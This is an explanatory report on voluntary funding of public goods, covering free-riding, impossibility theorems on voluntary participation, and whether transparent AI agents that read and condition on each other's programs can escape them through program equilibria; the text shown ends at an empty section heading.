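# Whether transparent AI agents can escape impossibility results for voluntary public goods funding

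## Public goods, voluntary participation and transparent agents

A public good is something that everyone in a group can enjoy at once and that no one can withhold from people who haven't paid for it. Street lighting, clean air and national defence are the usual examples. Because members get the same benefit whether or not they pay, each has a reason to leave the paying to others, and the group often ends up with less of the good than all its members would like. Governments usually deal with this by levying taxes. Economists have also asked whether a group could pay for such a good without compelling anyone. Some of their answers are impossibility theorems, which show that under stated conditions no set of rules gives every member a reason to join in.

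The theorems model agents that decide independently whether to join. If the agents are computer programs, one can read another's whole decision procedure before either acts, and a programmer can build in a promise that the agent cannot break. Whether such agents escape the theorems depends on which assumptions their transparency removes and which new ones it introduces.

### A game with 100 players

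The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the definition most economists use. A good is public if it is non-rival, meaning one person's enjoyment doesn't reduce another's, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can be kept from using it. A film in a cinema is non-rival, but the owner can turn away anyone without a ticket and so can fund the film through ticket sales. The owner of a streetlight can't do this, because the neighbours benefit from the light whether or not they helped to buy it. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding.

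A small game with 100 agents, each holding 1 unit of money, shows the difficulty. Each agent can keep its unit or give it to a common fund, and every unit given returns 0.05 units to each of the 100 agents, including the giver. One gift therefore creates 5 units of total benefit, but the giver gets back only 0.05.

| Number of other agents that give | Payoff from giving | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
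| 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 50 | 2.55 | 3.50 |
| 99 | 5 | 5.95 |

If all 100 agents give, each ends up with 5, and if none gives, each has 1. A lone free-rider among 99 givers gets 5.95. Whatever the others do, an agent ends up with 0.95 more by keeping its money than by giving it. Givers can still benefit when some members don't give. If only 21 give, each of them ends up with 1.05, slightly more than if no one gave, while the 79 who kept their money have 2.05.

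A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In this game's only Nash equilibrium, nobody gives. If all 100 agents give, each gets 5, but any one of them could get 5.95 by keeping its unit, so this is not an equilibrium. An agent's stand-alone payoff is the most it can secure when nobody else contributes, which here is 1. In other games it can exceed the money the agent starts with. For example, a shipowner with enough vessels might be better off building a lighthouse alone than going without one.

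Real people behave somewhat differently. In a typical laboratory version, ten students receive €10 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among all ten. Full contribution would give everyone €20, and a lone free-rider would get €28. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, total contributions in such experiments are typically between 40% and 60% of the optimum and fall when the group plays again. Some subjects care about fairness, or give as long as others do. The theorems concern agents whose payoffs already include everything they care about, so a taste for fairness changes the numbers in the table but not the reasoning. How closely AI agents resemble either the students or the model is an empirical question.

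Group size also matters. David Hume argued this in 1739–40, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people will not manage it, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. In modern terms, each of the two neighbours is pivotal, because his decision determines whether the meadow gets drained.

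### Being free to stay out

A group can try to improve on the bare game by adopting a mechanism, a concept the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced in 1960. In a mechanism, participants send messages, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). A message might be a bid, a vote or a statement of what the good is worth to the sender. In the 100-agent game, a very simple mechanism would take 1 unit from every agent that signs up.

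By the late 1970s economists had designed mechanisms that produce efficient amounts of a public good in equilibrium, and many regarded the free-rider problem as solved in theory. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, objected that this work implicitly assumed that everyone must take part. Their model has two stages. In the first, each agent decides whether to participate without knowing what the others decide. In the second, the agents that joined learn who else did and play the mechanism among themselves. An agent that stays out keeps all its money and still enjoys whatever the participants produce, but it has no influence over how much they produce.

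Saijo and Yamato's voluntary participation condition requires that each agent do at least as well by joining as by staying out while all the others join. The simple sign-up mechanism fails this condition, because joining yields 5 and staying out yields 5.95. Saijo and Yamato prove that a broad class of mechanisms also fails it. They contrast it with individual rationality, a weaker condition that economists had often used, which differs only in assuming that no one will produce the good if the agent stays out. The sign-up mechanism satisfies individual rationality, because joining yields 5 and going without the good yields 1.

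The others cannot change that expectation with a threat they would not want to carry out. Suppose the 99 announce that they will fund nothing unless the hundredth agent joins, and one of them, the treasurer, makes the final decision. If the hundredth agent stays out, each member gets 4.95 if the treasurer goes ahead anyway and 1 if the treasurer carries out the threat. A self-interested treasurer goes ahead, and the hundredth agent, foreseeing this, ignores the announcement. Game theorists rule out such empty threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means that the players' strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that could arise, including parts that are never reached. The threat would work only if something had removed the treasurer's choice beforehand.

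Taxation avoids the problem by removing the first stage. An agent that must pay cannot get 5.95, so it compares only 5 with the tax and 1 without it. Penalties work similarly. In the 100-agent game, if a fine above 0.95 is certain to be imposed on any agent that keeps its unit, giving is the better choice whatever the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Hobbesian solution, after Thomas Hobbes, and notes that the group now spends resources on monitoring and punishment that willing contributors would have saved. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes that the theory helps to justify paying for public goods out of taxes, because decision by consent so often conflicts with efficiency.

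### Moral public goods

Taxes need an authority with the power to compel, and they fall on people who do not want the good. Both drawbacks are important in *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A moral public good, such as the relief of distant poverty or an end to factory farming, is one that many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally. Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to contribute to the relief of poverty provided everyone else did. The satisfaction of having helped is not part of the public good, because only the donors feel it.

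Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the idea its name in *Moral public goods*. He imagined a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. Giving away a coin is worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. But if all thousand nobles give a coin each, the combined gifts are worth ten coins to each noble, who gave up only one.

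Forethought applies this reasoning to a far richer future. In its example, a million people own a galaxy each, and each values private projects a thousand times as highly as a good that everyone shares. Acting alone, each spends everything on private projects. If they all switched to the shared good, each would get a million times as much of it as they could fund alone, which is a thousandfold gain by their own standards. The size of the gain depends on the assumption that value grows in proportion to resources. People who devote a fixed share of their wealth to shared causes, as many donors seem to do now, would not spend more on them even if coordination made them cheaper.

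The authors were initially optimistic about voluntary contracts, expecting superintelligent AI to lower transaction costs and make promises credible, but they came to think the free-rider problem "surprisingly hard to escape". Even with these improvements, each person would rather have the others sign. The essay supports this with a model of contracts that take effect only if enough people sign, and it raises the possibility that agents might alter their own values to avoid paying. For now, it favors governments that can tax.

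This is a judgement rather than a proof. Forethought spent less time on multi-round mechanisms and thinks one might work. It also concedes that a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs might succeed among perfectly rational agents whose preferences others can read. Transparent agents are meant to fit at least part of that description.

### Reading, committing and conditioning

A transparent agent has a program or binding commitment that others can read before they act. A program shows what the agent would do in every situation the code covers, but it is not binding if its owner can replace it after others have read it. A commitment reveals only the promise and how it is enforced, not the rest of the agent's reasoning.

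Reading, in either form, does not by itself help to fund anything. An agent that inspects 99 programs and finds that each will give no matter what has just learned that it can safely collect 5.95. The incentives change when agents also condition on what they read, that is, when they make their own action depend on it. If each of the 99 gives only when all the other agents give, the hundredth agent's choice is between 5 and 1, and it stands where Hume's neighbours stood. (When every program waits on every other, it takes some care to say what any of them will do, a problem that the theory of program equilibrium addresses.)

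In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) classified commitments as unilateral or multilateral, and as unconditional or conditional. An agent can make a unilateral commitment alone, whereas a multilateral one, such as a legal contract, takes effect when several parties consent. An unconditional commitment fixes an action in advance, while a conditional one makes the action depend on what others do or on some outside event. They illustrated the power of conditions with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If one player can bind herself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other will prefer to cooperate too, which solves the dilemma. If she instead commits to cooperate unconditionally, the other player still does better by defecting.

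One such promise is not enough in a larger group. In the 100-agent game, an agent whose 1-unit gift triggers one other gift gets back 0.10. It gains from giving only if at least 20 other gifts depend on its own, since 21 gifts return 1.05. Many commitments therefore have to be conditional on one another. Dafoe and colleagues give a political example, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national vote if enough other states do the same. Each state commits separately, and together the pledges amount to a joint agreement.

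Unilateral conditional commitments are rare among people. Dafoe and colleagues think this is probably because they require someone to bind herself to a complicated pattern of behaviour. A program specifies such a pattern exactly, which is much of the reason this report asks about AI agents. They also listed three technologies that might make the binding credible without a central authority: cryptographic protocols, tamper-resistant hardware, and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. This was a research agenda in 2020, and they did not describe any agents that had done this.

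### Two separate obstacles

In the 100-agent game, everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else, so the only obstacle to a payoff of 5 each is that agents are free to stay out. Now suppose that some agents get 0.05 from each unit given and others get nothing, and that each agent alone knows which type it is. These private valuations create another obstacle, because an agent that wants the good can pretend that it doesn't. Paul Samuelson, who developed the modern theory of public goods, wrote in 1954 that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals".

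Compulsion does not solve this problem. A government that could observe preferences could charge each citizen according to the benefit received, but it cannot observe them, and citizens who expect their tax to depend on their answers have a reason to understate how much they benefit. The problem also remains when nobody can free-ride from outside. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a 1990 result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite on projects that need unanimous consent, where a single refusal stops the project for everyone. When valuations are private, the probability that the group funds the project falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the project could make them all better off. The Academy suggests that the unanimity requirement may partly explain why French villages drained their marshes much later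 than English ones, which had no such requirement.

Dafoe and colleagues report a similar division in political science, where prominent scholars trace every failure of cooperation between rational agents to a problem of information or commitment. A conditional commitment that others can read may be enough to solve the commitment problem created by the freedom to stay out. It doesn't solve the information problem, because it need not disclose what the good is worth to the agent making it. An agent can sincerely bind itself to terms that suit a valuation it has made up.

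## The theorem that full participation cannot be guaranteed

Saijo and Yamato's first study of voluntary participation, *A Voluntary Participation Game with a Non-excludable Public Good* (1999), covered groups whose members all have the same tastes and wealth. Their *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (2009) extended the result to agents that differ from one another and to mechanisms of almost any design. Both papers assume complete information, where agents know one another's tastes and wealth, so the only obstacle, as in the 100-agent game, is that agents are free to stay out.

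### What a would-be leaver compares

In the two-stage model, each agent starts with some money, and one unit of money always buys one unit of the public good. Saijo and Yamato use the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as an example, where ratifying the treaty counts as joining. The United States announced in March 2001 that it would not ratify.

Suppose that an agent starts with w units of money and would have x left after paying its share. If everyone joins, the group gets Y units of the good. If everyone but this agent joins, the others produce Z units. The voluntary participation condition then requires, for every agent, that

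payoff from (x, Y) ≥ payoff from (w, Z),

while individual rationality requires only that

payoff from (x, Y) ≥ payoff from (w, 0).

Z cannot be negative, and no agent is worse off with more of the good, so every agent likes (w, Z) at least as much as (w, 0). The first condition is therefore stronger.

If the remaining agents could reach several equilibria, Saijo and Yamato assume that an agent who leaves expects the one with the least of the public good. This makes leaving less attractive, so a mechanism that cannot keep such an agent could not keep a more optimistic one either. The theorems also hold for any kind of equilibrium among the participants, as long as information is complete. This includes strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of participants can gain by changing strategies together, so better cooperation among agents who have already joined would not guarantee full participation.

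### Two agents that each prefer to stay out

Much of the earlier research aimed at the Lindahl allocation. Each agent faces its own price per unit of the public good and chooses how much it would like at that price. In a Lindahl allocation, the prices lead all the agents to choose the same amount, and their payments exactly cover its cost. The result is individually rational and efficient, meaning that no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1979 that, under suitable conditions, it is the only individually rational and efficient outcome that a mechanism can bring about in Nash equilibrium. A Lindahl mechanism produces the Lindahl allocation for whichever agents join.

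Saijo and Yamato give an example with two agents. Agent 1 has 3 units of money and agent 2 has 4. An agent's payoff is the money it has left plus b ln y, where y is the amount of the good and b measures how strongly the agent values it. The value of b is 2 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2. Because ln is the natural logarithm, each additional unit of the good is worth less than the one before.

At a price p per unit, an agent with taste parameter b wants b/p units. With prices of 0.40 for agent 1 and 0.60 for agent 2, both want 5 units, and the prices add up to the unit cost of 1. Agent 1 pays 2, agent 2 pays 3, and each has 1 left. Agent 1's payoff is 1 + 2 ln 5, or 4.219, and agent 2's is 1 + 3 ln 5, or 5.828.

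If agent 1 stays out, the mechanism serves only agent 2, who faces the full price of 1 and buys 3 units. Agent 1 keeps all its money and benefits from those 3 units, for a payoff of 3 + 2 ln 3, or 5.197. If agent 2 stays out instead, agent 1 buys 2 units, and agent 2 gets 4 + 3 ln 2, or 6.079. Each agent therefore does better by staying out when the other joins. Each cell below gives agent 1's payoff first.

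| | Agent 2 joins | Agent 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 joins | 4.219, 5.828 | 2.386, 6.079 |
| Agent 1 stays out | 5.197, 4.296 | no good produced |

With these payoffs, having none of the good is infinitely bad, so individual rationality holds automatically, and an agent that expects the other to stay out will join. In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, exactly one agent joins and pays for everything, and in this example the group ends up with 2 or 3 units of the good instead of 5. *A Voluntary Participation Game through a Unit-by-Unit Cost Share Mechanism* (Nishimura and Shinohara, 2007) compares a similar game to Hawk–Dove, in which each player wants the other to give way. The theorem thus does not predict that nobody will pay, which is the outcome in the 100-agent game.

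### Why the least interested agent leaves

The result holds for other numbers too. Saijo and Yamato prove in their Theorem 2 that every Lindahl mechanism violates the voluntary participation condition whenever agents have payoffs of this form. The theorem assumes only that there are at least two agents and that each has more money than its taste parameter, so that each can afford its share.

For the proof, let B be the sum of all the agents' taste parameters. If everyone joins, the mechanism produces B units, and an agent with taste parameter b pays b. If that agent leaves, it saves b and the others produce B − b units. Its net gain from joining is therefore

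b × [ln(B / (B − b)) − 1].

The agent with the smallest taste parameter gains by leaving. Each of the other n − 1 agents has a parameter at least as large, so theirs add up to at least (n − 1)b. This means B / (B − b) is at most n / (n − 1), and the logarithm is at most ln n − ln(n − 1). This bound is 0.693 for two agents and smaller for larger groups. The logarithm is therefore always below 1, which makes the expression in brackets negative. For agent 1 in the example, the formula gives 2 × [ln(5/3) − 1], or −0.978, which equals 4.219 − 5.197.

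The same formula implies that an agent will join only if its taste parameter is more than e − 1 (about 1.72) times the sum of all the others'. At most one agent in any group can be that keen, and none can if the group contains two agents of every type.

Saijo and Yamato also consider Cobb–Douglas preferences, a standard form in which the payoff is α ln x + (1 − α) ln y. In the Lindahl allocation, an agent keeps a fraction α of its money and spends the rest on the public good. Full participation is possible for some values of α, but the range shrinks quickly as the group grows. The agent that contributes least gains by leaving if its α is above a critical value α(n), which is the solution of α ln α / (α − 1) = ln(n / (n − 1)).

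| Number of agents | α(n) | Share of its money the smallest contributor must be giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50000 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.20246 | 79.8% |
| 5 | 0.08186 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 0.02886 | 97.1% |
| 100 | 0.00155 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.00011 | 99.99% |

In a group of ten, everyone will join only if even the smallest contributor wants to spend at least 97.1% of its money on the public good. Saijo and Yamato take this as support for the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 conjecture that larger groups are less likely to provide a public good.

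### Mechanisms of almost any design

The Lindahl mechanism sets what each agent pays, but Saijo and Yamato show that the same problem arises in the voluntary contribution mechanism, where each participant decides how much to give. In the two-agent example, if both agents join this mechanism, agent 2 gives 3 units and agent 1 gives nothing, because a further unit would be worth only 2/3 to it. Agent 2 ends up with 4.296. If agent 2 stays out instead, agent 1 buys 2 units and agent 2 gets 6.079.

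Agent 2 wants to leave the mechanism, even though it could stay and give nothing, because once inside it would rather top up the good than go without, and agent 1 knows this. If agent 2 stays out, it can't top up the good. Shinohara (2012), in *Participation and Demand Levels for a Joint Project*, observes that agents in such games can commit to free-riding by not participating. The two-stage game thus gives every agent one binding commitment, to contribute nothing, and gives the others no comparable way to respond.

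Saijo and Yamato then drop the requirement that the mechanism be efficient or individually rational. They still require that it have an equilibrium whichever agents join, and that every equilibrium outcome be feasible, meaning that the participants' payments match the cost of the good. For two agents, they add the Robinson Crusoe condition, under which a sole participant gets the outcome that is best for it. For larger groups, they instead use contribution monotonicity, under which the total paid by the earlier participants does not rise when one more agent joins. Lindahl mechanisms and the voluntary contribution mechanism satisfy both conditions for the preferences discussed above.

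| Theorem | Agents | Condition on the mechanism, besides equilibrium and feasibility | Condition on the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | Robinson Crusoe condition | Cobb–Douglas preferences; both have α above 0.5, and each would buy the same amount of the good if alone |
| 8 | 2 | Robinson Crusoe condition | Payoffs of the form x + b ln y; the larger b is less than about 1.65 times the smaller |
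| 9 | 2 or more | Contribution monotonicity | At least one agent, when staying out while the others join, values another unit of money at least as much as another unit of the good |

Whenever the conditions in a row hold, the mechanism violates the voluntary participation condition.

The two-agent example meets the conditions of Theorem 8, since 3 is 1.5 times 2, so no mechanism can guarantee that both agents participate. By the Robinson Crusoe condition, an agent left alone will buy the amount it wants, so agent 1 can get 5.197 by staying out and agent 2 can get 6.079. A mechanism that keeps both must give them at least 11.276 in total. With 7 units of money between them, the agents can reach a total payoff of at most 2 + 5 ln 5, or 10.047, by producing 5 units of the good, so at least one of them prefers to leave however the mechanism divides the cost.

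The theorem depends on the restriction on tastes. Suppose the taste parameters were 1 and 10, and the second agent had more than 11 units of money. A mechanism could produce 11 units of the good and charge the whole cost to the second agent. Both agents would join. The first would pay nothing and get slightly more of the good than if it stayed out. If the second stayed out, it would get only the single unit that the first would buy.

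Theorem 9 is the most general of these results. Its proof compares what an agent pays by joining with what it gets in return. Suppose every other agent has joined. By contribution monotonicity, the others will not pay more if this agent joins too, so it gets at most one unit of the good for each unit of money it pays. By assumption, if it stays out, it values another unit of money at least as much as another unit of the good. As it pays more, its remaining money becomes more valuable to it and additional units of the good become less valuable, so joining must leave it worse off. In the two-agent example, when agent 1 stays out it has 3 units of the good, and one more would be worth only about 0.67 to it. In the 100-agent game, the return on a unit given is 0.05.

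The proof would not work for a mechanism in which the others give more because a new agent has joined, as in a matching pledge, since the new agent's payment would bring more than one unit of the good per unit of money. Theorems 7 and 8 cover matching schemes too, but only for two agents, and only if a sole participant still buys as much of the good as it likes.

Saijo and Yamato point out that their result also depends on every agent having free access to the technology for producing the good. If only the designer of the mechanism could produce it, and could cancel the project unless everyone joined, an agent who opted out would get none of the good. The voluntary participation condition would then reduce to individual rationality, and ordinary mechanisms should work well. But the designer would need enough power to stop all the agents from producing the good themselves.

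### Bargaining among those who turn up

Another criticism starts from the Coase theorem, which says that people who can enforce voluntary agreements at no cost will reach efficient outcomes. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that this overlooks an earlier voluntary choice. People must first decide independently whether to take part in the bargaining, and only those who do can reach an agreement.

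In Dixit and Olson's model, the group either builds a single public project or does not, and those who choose to take part bargain without friction. The outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, a more hopeful result than Saijo and Yamato's. But even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. Forethought initially hoped that advanced AI would lower the costs of reaching agreements, but in this model lowering them is not enough unless they fall to zero. Dixit and Olson also describe a form of coercion that restores efficiency.

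Another difficulty is deciding who will pay. In an equilibrium where some agents join and others stay out, everyone prefers to stay out, and identical agents have no obvious way to assign the roles. Economists therefore often study symmetric equilibria, in which each agent joins with the same probability. Wakayama and Yamato (2019), in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, give an example with two agents that have 10 units of money each and Cobb–Douglas preferences with α = 0.7. Under any mechanism that treats identical participants alike and is efficient for those who join, each agent gets a utility of 6.68 if both join. If only one joins, the participant gets 5.43 and the outsider gets 6.97. In the symmetric equilibrium, each joins with about 95% probability.

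Under the voluntary contribution mechanism, that probability is about 90%. It falls under both kinds of mechanism as the number of agents grows, but the ranking eventually reverses. In Wakayama and Yamato's calculations, when there are enough agents and they value the good highly enough, the voluntary contribution mechanism produces more of the good and higher expected payoffs than mechanisms that are efficient for participants but can discourage participation.

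### Charging the likeliest leaver more

Saijo and Yamato assume that, after one agent leaves, the others decide again how to act. Healy, in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations*, considers a simpler departure. After the mechanism has chosen an outcome and set each agent's payment, one agent withholds its payment, and the others' payments still go towards the good. Healy's equilibrium participation condition requires that no agent prefer to do this. The condition is stronger than individual rationality, but the outcome of the voluntary contribution mechanism always satisfies it, because each agent could already have chosen to give nothing. The voluntary contribution mechanism fails Saijo and Yamato's test because the others give more when one agent leaves.

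Healy's condition allows a remedy in small groups, which is to ask more of the agent with the stronger temptation to withhold payment. In one example, two agents have 50 units of money each, a unit of the good costs 10, and the efficient amount is 4 units. If each is asked for 20, agent 1 gets a payoff of 82 when both pay but 84 when it withholds. If agent 1 is instead asked for 30 and agent 2 for 10, both prefer to pay. Agent 1 gets 72 by paying and 69 by withholding, while agent 2 gets 204 by paying and 200 by withholding. Agent 1's payment now funds 3 units of the good instead of 2, so withholding it would reduce the amount provided by more.

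This cannot work for everyone at once, since only a few agents can each be responsible for a large part of the cost. It also fails if every agent values each unit of the good, even the first, at less than it costs. Someone then always prefers to withhold, so the only outcome that satisfies the condition is for everyone to keep their money. The 100-agent game is an example.

Healy proves a more general result for large groups. It covers any economy where preferences are continuous and increase with both money and the good, and where the production technology is continuous and its marginal cost does not fall. Healy divides each agent's money among more and more copies of that agent, scaling their preferences so that small sums matter to agents with little money. As the number of copies increases, the outcomes that satisfy equilibrium participation converge to the one in which nobody pays anything.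 Each copy's payment still matters to it, but the payment's effect on the amount of the good becomes negligible.

The result depends on how the economy grows. If each copy instead keeps the original agent's full wealth, one very enthusiastic agent may still be willing to fund some of the good alone, no matter how many others there are. Healy concludes that coercion is "absolutely necessary" for mechanisms to achieve desirable outcomes. Coercion here includes both fines and a credible threat to produce nothing if anyone withdraws.

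### Goods that come in whole units

The analysis changes if the good comes in whole units, because the group may then lose an entire unit when one agent leaves. Suppose a project costs 10 and each of five agents values it at 4. If exactly three join, their combined benefit of 12 exceeds the cost, and each can pay a third of the cost and still benefit. If one of the three leaves, the remaining two value the project at only 8 and will not build it. Each of the three is therefore pivotal and has a reason to stay. The other two agents enjoy the project for free, but the outcome is still efficient, since efficiency requires only that someone pay for the project.

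Nishimura and Shinohara extend this reasoning to goods with several units. In their game, agents decide for each unit whether to help pay for it, and the game continues to the next unit only if the participants cover the cost of the current one. They prove that this game has an efficient subgame-perfect equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the participants' combined benefit from each unit, including what they expect to gain from later units, covers its cost but would fall short if any one of them left. They compare this to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, which its members tightened at a series of later conferences.

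Inefficient equilibria also exist. In the five-agent example, if every agent expects no one else to join, none gains by joining alone. Nishimura and Shinohara rule these equilibria out by requiring that an equilibrium also withstand joint deviations by groups of agents, which amounts to assuming that agents can coordinate.

Shinohara finds a similar pattern for goods that are useful to an agent only above a certain level. In one example, three cities at increasing distances from a metropolis plan a road, and each benefits only if the road reaches it. An efficient equilibrium exists when every agent has a single threshold of this kind, but when agents have several thresholds, in some cases every equilibrium is inefficient. Shinohara also reports an earlier result that, even when the good comes in whole units, the group produces an inefficient amount if agents decide only once whether to join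 and the efficient amount requires many participants.

### Turning a refusal into a message

A standard mechanism receives no message from an agent that stays out and cannot take its money. *A solution to problems of non-participation in β∗-core mechanisms* (Samejima, 2016) proposes a mechanism that also lets agents stay out and keep their money. But it treats a refusal, or even silence, as a message, so the participants' contributions can depend on it.

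At the start, nobody is a participant. Each agent says whether it will join and reports its beliefs about everyone's preferences, a proposed outcome, and a whole number. The next step depends on how many agents refuse to join.

- If all the agents join, they play the original mechanism.
- If exactly one refuses, the mechanism directs the participants' resources so that the refuser can do no better than its least preferred outcome under the original mechanism. It works this out from preferences that another agent reported.
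- If two or more refuse, the mechanism asks them in turn whether they want to change their minds. If all of them eventually join, it carries out the proposal of the refuser that named the largest number. If some still refuse, it uses the participants' resources to ensure that they cannot all benefit from doing so.

A Lindahl mechanism can be redesigned to deter refusals by having the participants contribute nothing when someone refuses to join. In Saijo and Yamato's example, if agent 1 refuses, agent 2 cannot pay for any of the good. The best agent 1 can then do is buy 2 units itself, which gives it its stand-alone payoff of 2.386, compared with 4.219 from joining. Agent 2 would get 4.296 by refusing and 5.828 by joining, so both join. Samejima proves that the redesigned mechanism has the same subgame-perfect equilibrium outcomes as the original would have if everyone had to take part.

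This is consistent with Saijo and Yamato's theorem because the redesigned mechanism violates its assumptions. The Robinson Crusoe condition requires that a lone participant get the outcome it would choose, which no longer happens. Contribution monotonicity also fails, since the others begin to pay when the last agent joins. The deterrent is credible because participants have given the mechanism control of their money and cannot withdraw, so nobody is in the treasurer's position of preferring to go ahead with the project after all.

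The scheme works only if agents know one another's preferences well enough to report them and something enforces the participants' surrender of control. Samejima's proof also applies only to mechanisms whose outcomes lie in the β*-core, the set of outcomes where the remaining agents can always deter any group from breaking away. Lindahl allocations belong to this core if preferences are strictly convex, meaning that agents prefer a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one. Samejima leaves open whether a similar redesign can work for other outcomes.

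### Spite in the laboratory

People in experiments have sometimes done as badly as the theory predicts. In the laboratory test reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, only a few players joined a coalition when the rules required members to take full account of the benefits they created for one another. However, when Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, groups came closer to full efficiency than the theory predicts, though they still fell short of it. Larger groups exceeded the prediction by more.

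Timothy Cason, Saijo, Yamato and another colleague published experiments on the voluntary contribution mechanism in 2002 and 2004, in which subjects could choose whether to participate. The theory predicted that cooperation would not emerge, but Saijo and Yamato report that it did, through spiteful behaviour, which means accepting a lower payoff in order to reduce someone else's.

In Wakayama and Yamato's two-agent example, a spiteful response can make joining worthwhile. Under the voluntary contribution mechanism, each agent gets 6.39 if both join. If only one joins, its best choice is to give 3 units, which yields 5.43 for itself and 6.97 for the outsider. If it spitefully gives only 2 units, its own payoff falls slightly, to 5.28, but the outsider's falls to 6.17, less than the 6.39 it would have got by joining. An agent that expects this response will join, even if it cares only about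 its own payoff.

A self-interested participant would not respond this way, because it does better by giving 3 units once the other has stayed out. The theorems therefore still hold for agents whose payoffs match the model, but the experiments suggest that some people's payoffs do not. Saijo and Yamato left reconciling the theory with the experiments to future research.

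## How programs that read each other change the theorem's assumptions

Even agents that feel no spite can credibly threaten to give less after a refusal. They can do this if each agent hands its decision in advance to a program that the others can read and its owner can no longer change.

### Submitting programs instead of actions

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the others and then outputs an action, such as an amount to give, and the players receive the payoffs those actions bring in the original game. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes it as an equilibrium between the programs' designers, who play one game while their programs play another.

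*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term with an example that resembles a small public good. Two programmers each decide whether to share some private disk space with the public. Both would rather both share than neither, but each would most like to keep their own space closed while the other shares. Suppose both submit a program with this instruction: "If the other program is identical to this one, share; otherwise, don't." The texts match, so both share. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program won't share, and the deviator gets at most what they would get if neither shared, so neither programmer can gain by deviating.

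Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament in which programs read their opponents before playing a single round. Each player scores 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scores 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Suppose five programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves and five that always defect all play one another once. Each exact-copy program then scores 13 and each defector 9. Just before the article went to print, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, also list a 1998 treatment by Ariel Rubinstein among the forerunners of program equilibrium.

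A program cannot recognise its own copy by storing its full text for comparison, because the stored text would have to include another stored text, and so on without end. Howard's solution is a program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the first part of its opponent matches the quoted passage, and that the rest consists of that passage in quotation marks. Only an identical program passes both checks. Tennenholtz's programming language makes this construction unnecessary by letting a program refer directly to its own text.

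Comparing texts also avoids the circularity that arises when every agent waits to see what the others do. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, study promises that depend directly on other players' actions. If one person will go on holiday exactly when a friend goes, and the friend will go exactly when the first person stays at home, no outcome is consistent with both promises. If the friend will instead go exactly when the first person goes, they could both go or both stay at home. Howard pointed out that programs that try to predict each other by running each other's code can have a similar problem, because each may wait forever for the other to finish. A program can check whether two texts match without running either of them.

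### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support far more than mutual cooperation in two-player games. The result depends on each player's threat point, which is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as it can. For player i, the threat point is

v_i = min (over the others' strategies) of max (over i's own strategies) of i's payoff.

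The theorem is that any combination of strategies that gives every player at least its threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. Economists call such results folk theorems. They are best known from repeated games, where players can punish a deviation in later rounds. In a program game, players act only once, and the other players' programs already contain the punishment when the deviator submits its own.

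The proof constructs a single program text for all the players to submit. The text lists each player's agreed strategy and, for each possible deviator, the strategy each other player should use to hold the deviator to its threat point. A program looks up which player it is acting for and then compares its own text with the other programs, one at a time. If it finds a mismatch, it plays its part in punishing the player who submitted the different text and stops. If all the texts match, it plays its agreed strategy.

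When everyone submits this program, the agreed outcome follows. A player that submits a different one gets at most its threat-point payoff, which is no higher than its agreed payoff. Identical programs can still set different contributions for different players, because each program's output can depend on which player submitted it.

In a funding game, the worst thing the others can do to an agent is give nothing, so its threat point equals its stand-alone payoff. No program equilibrium can leave it with less, because it could submit a program that ignores the others and buys the amount it would buy alone. In the 100-agent game the threat point is 1. All 100 agents can submit a program that gives the agent's unit if every other program is identical and keeps it otherwise. Each agent then gets 5, while any agent that deviates gets at most 1.

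### The smallest threat that works

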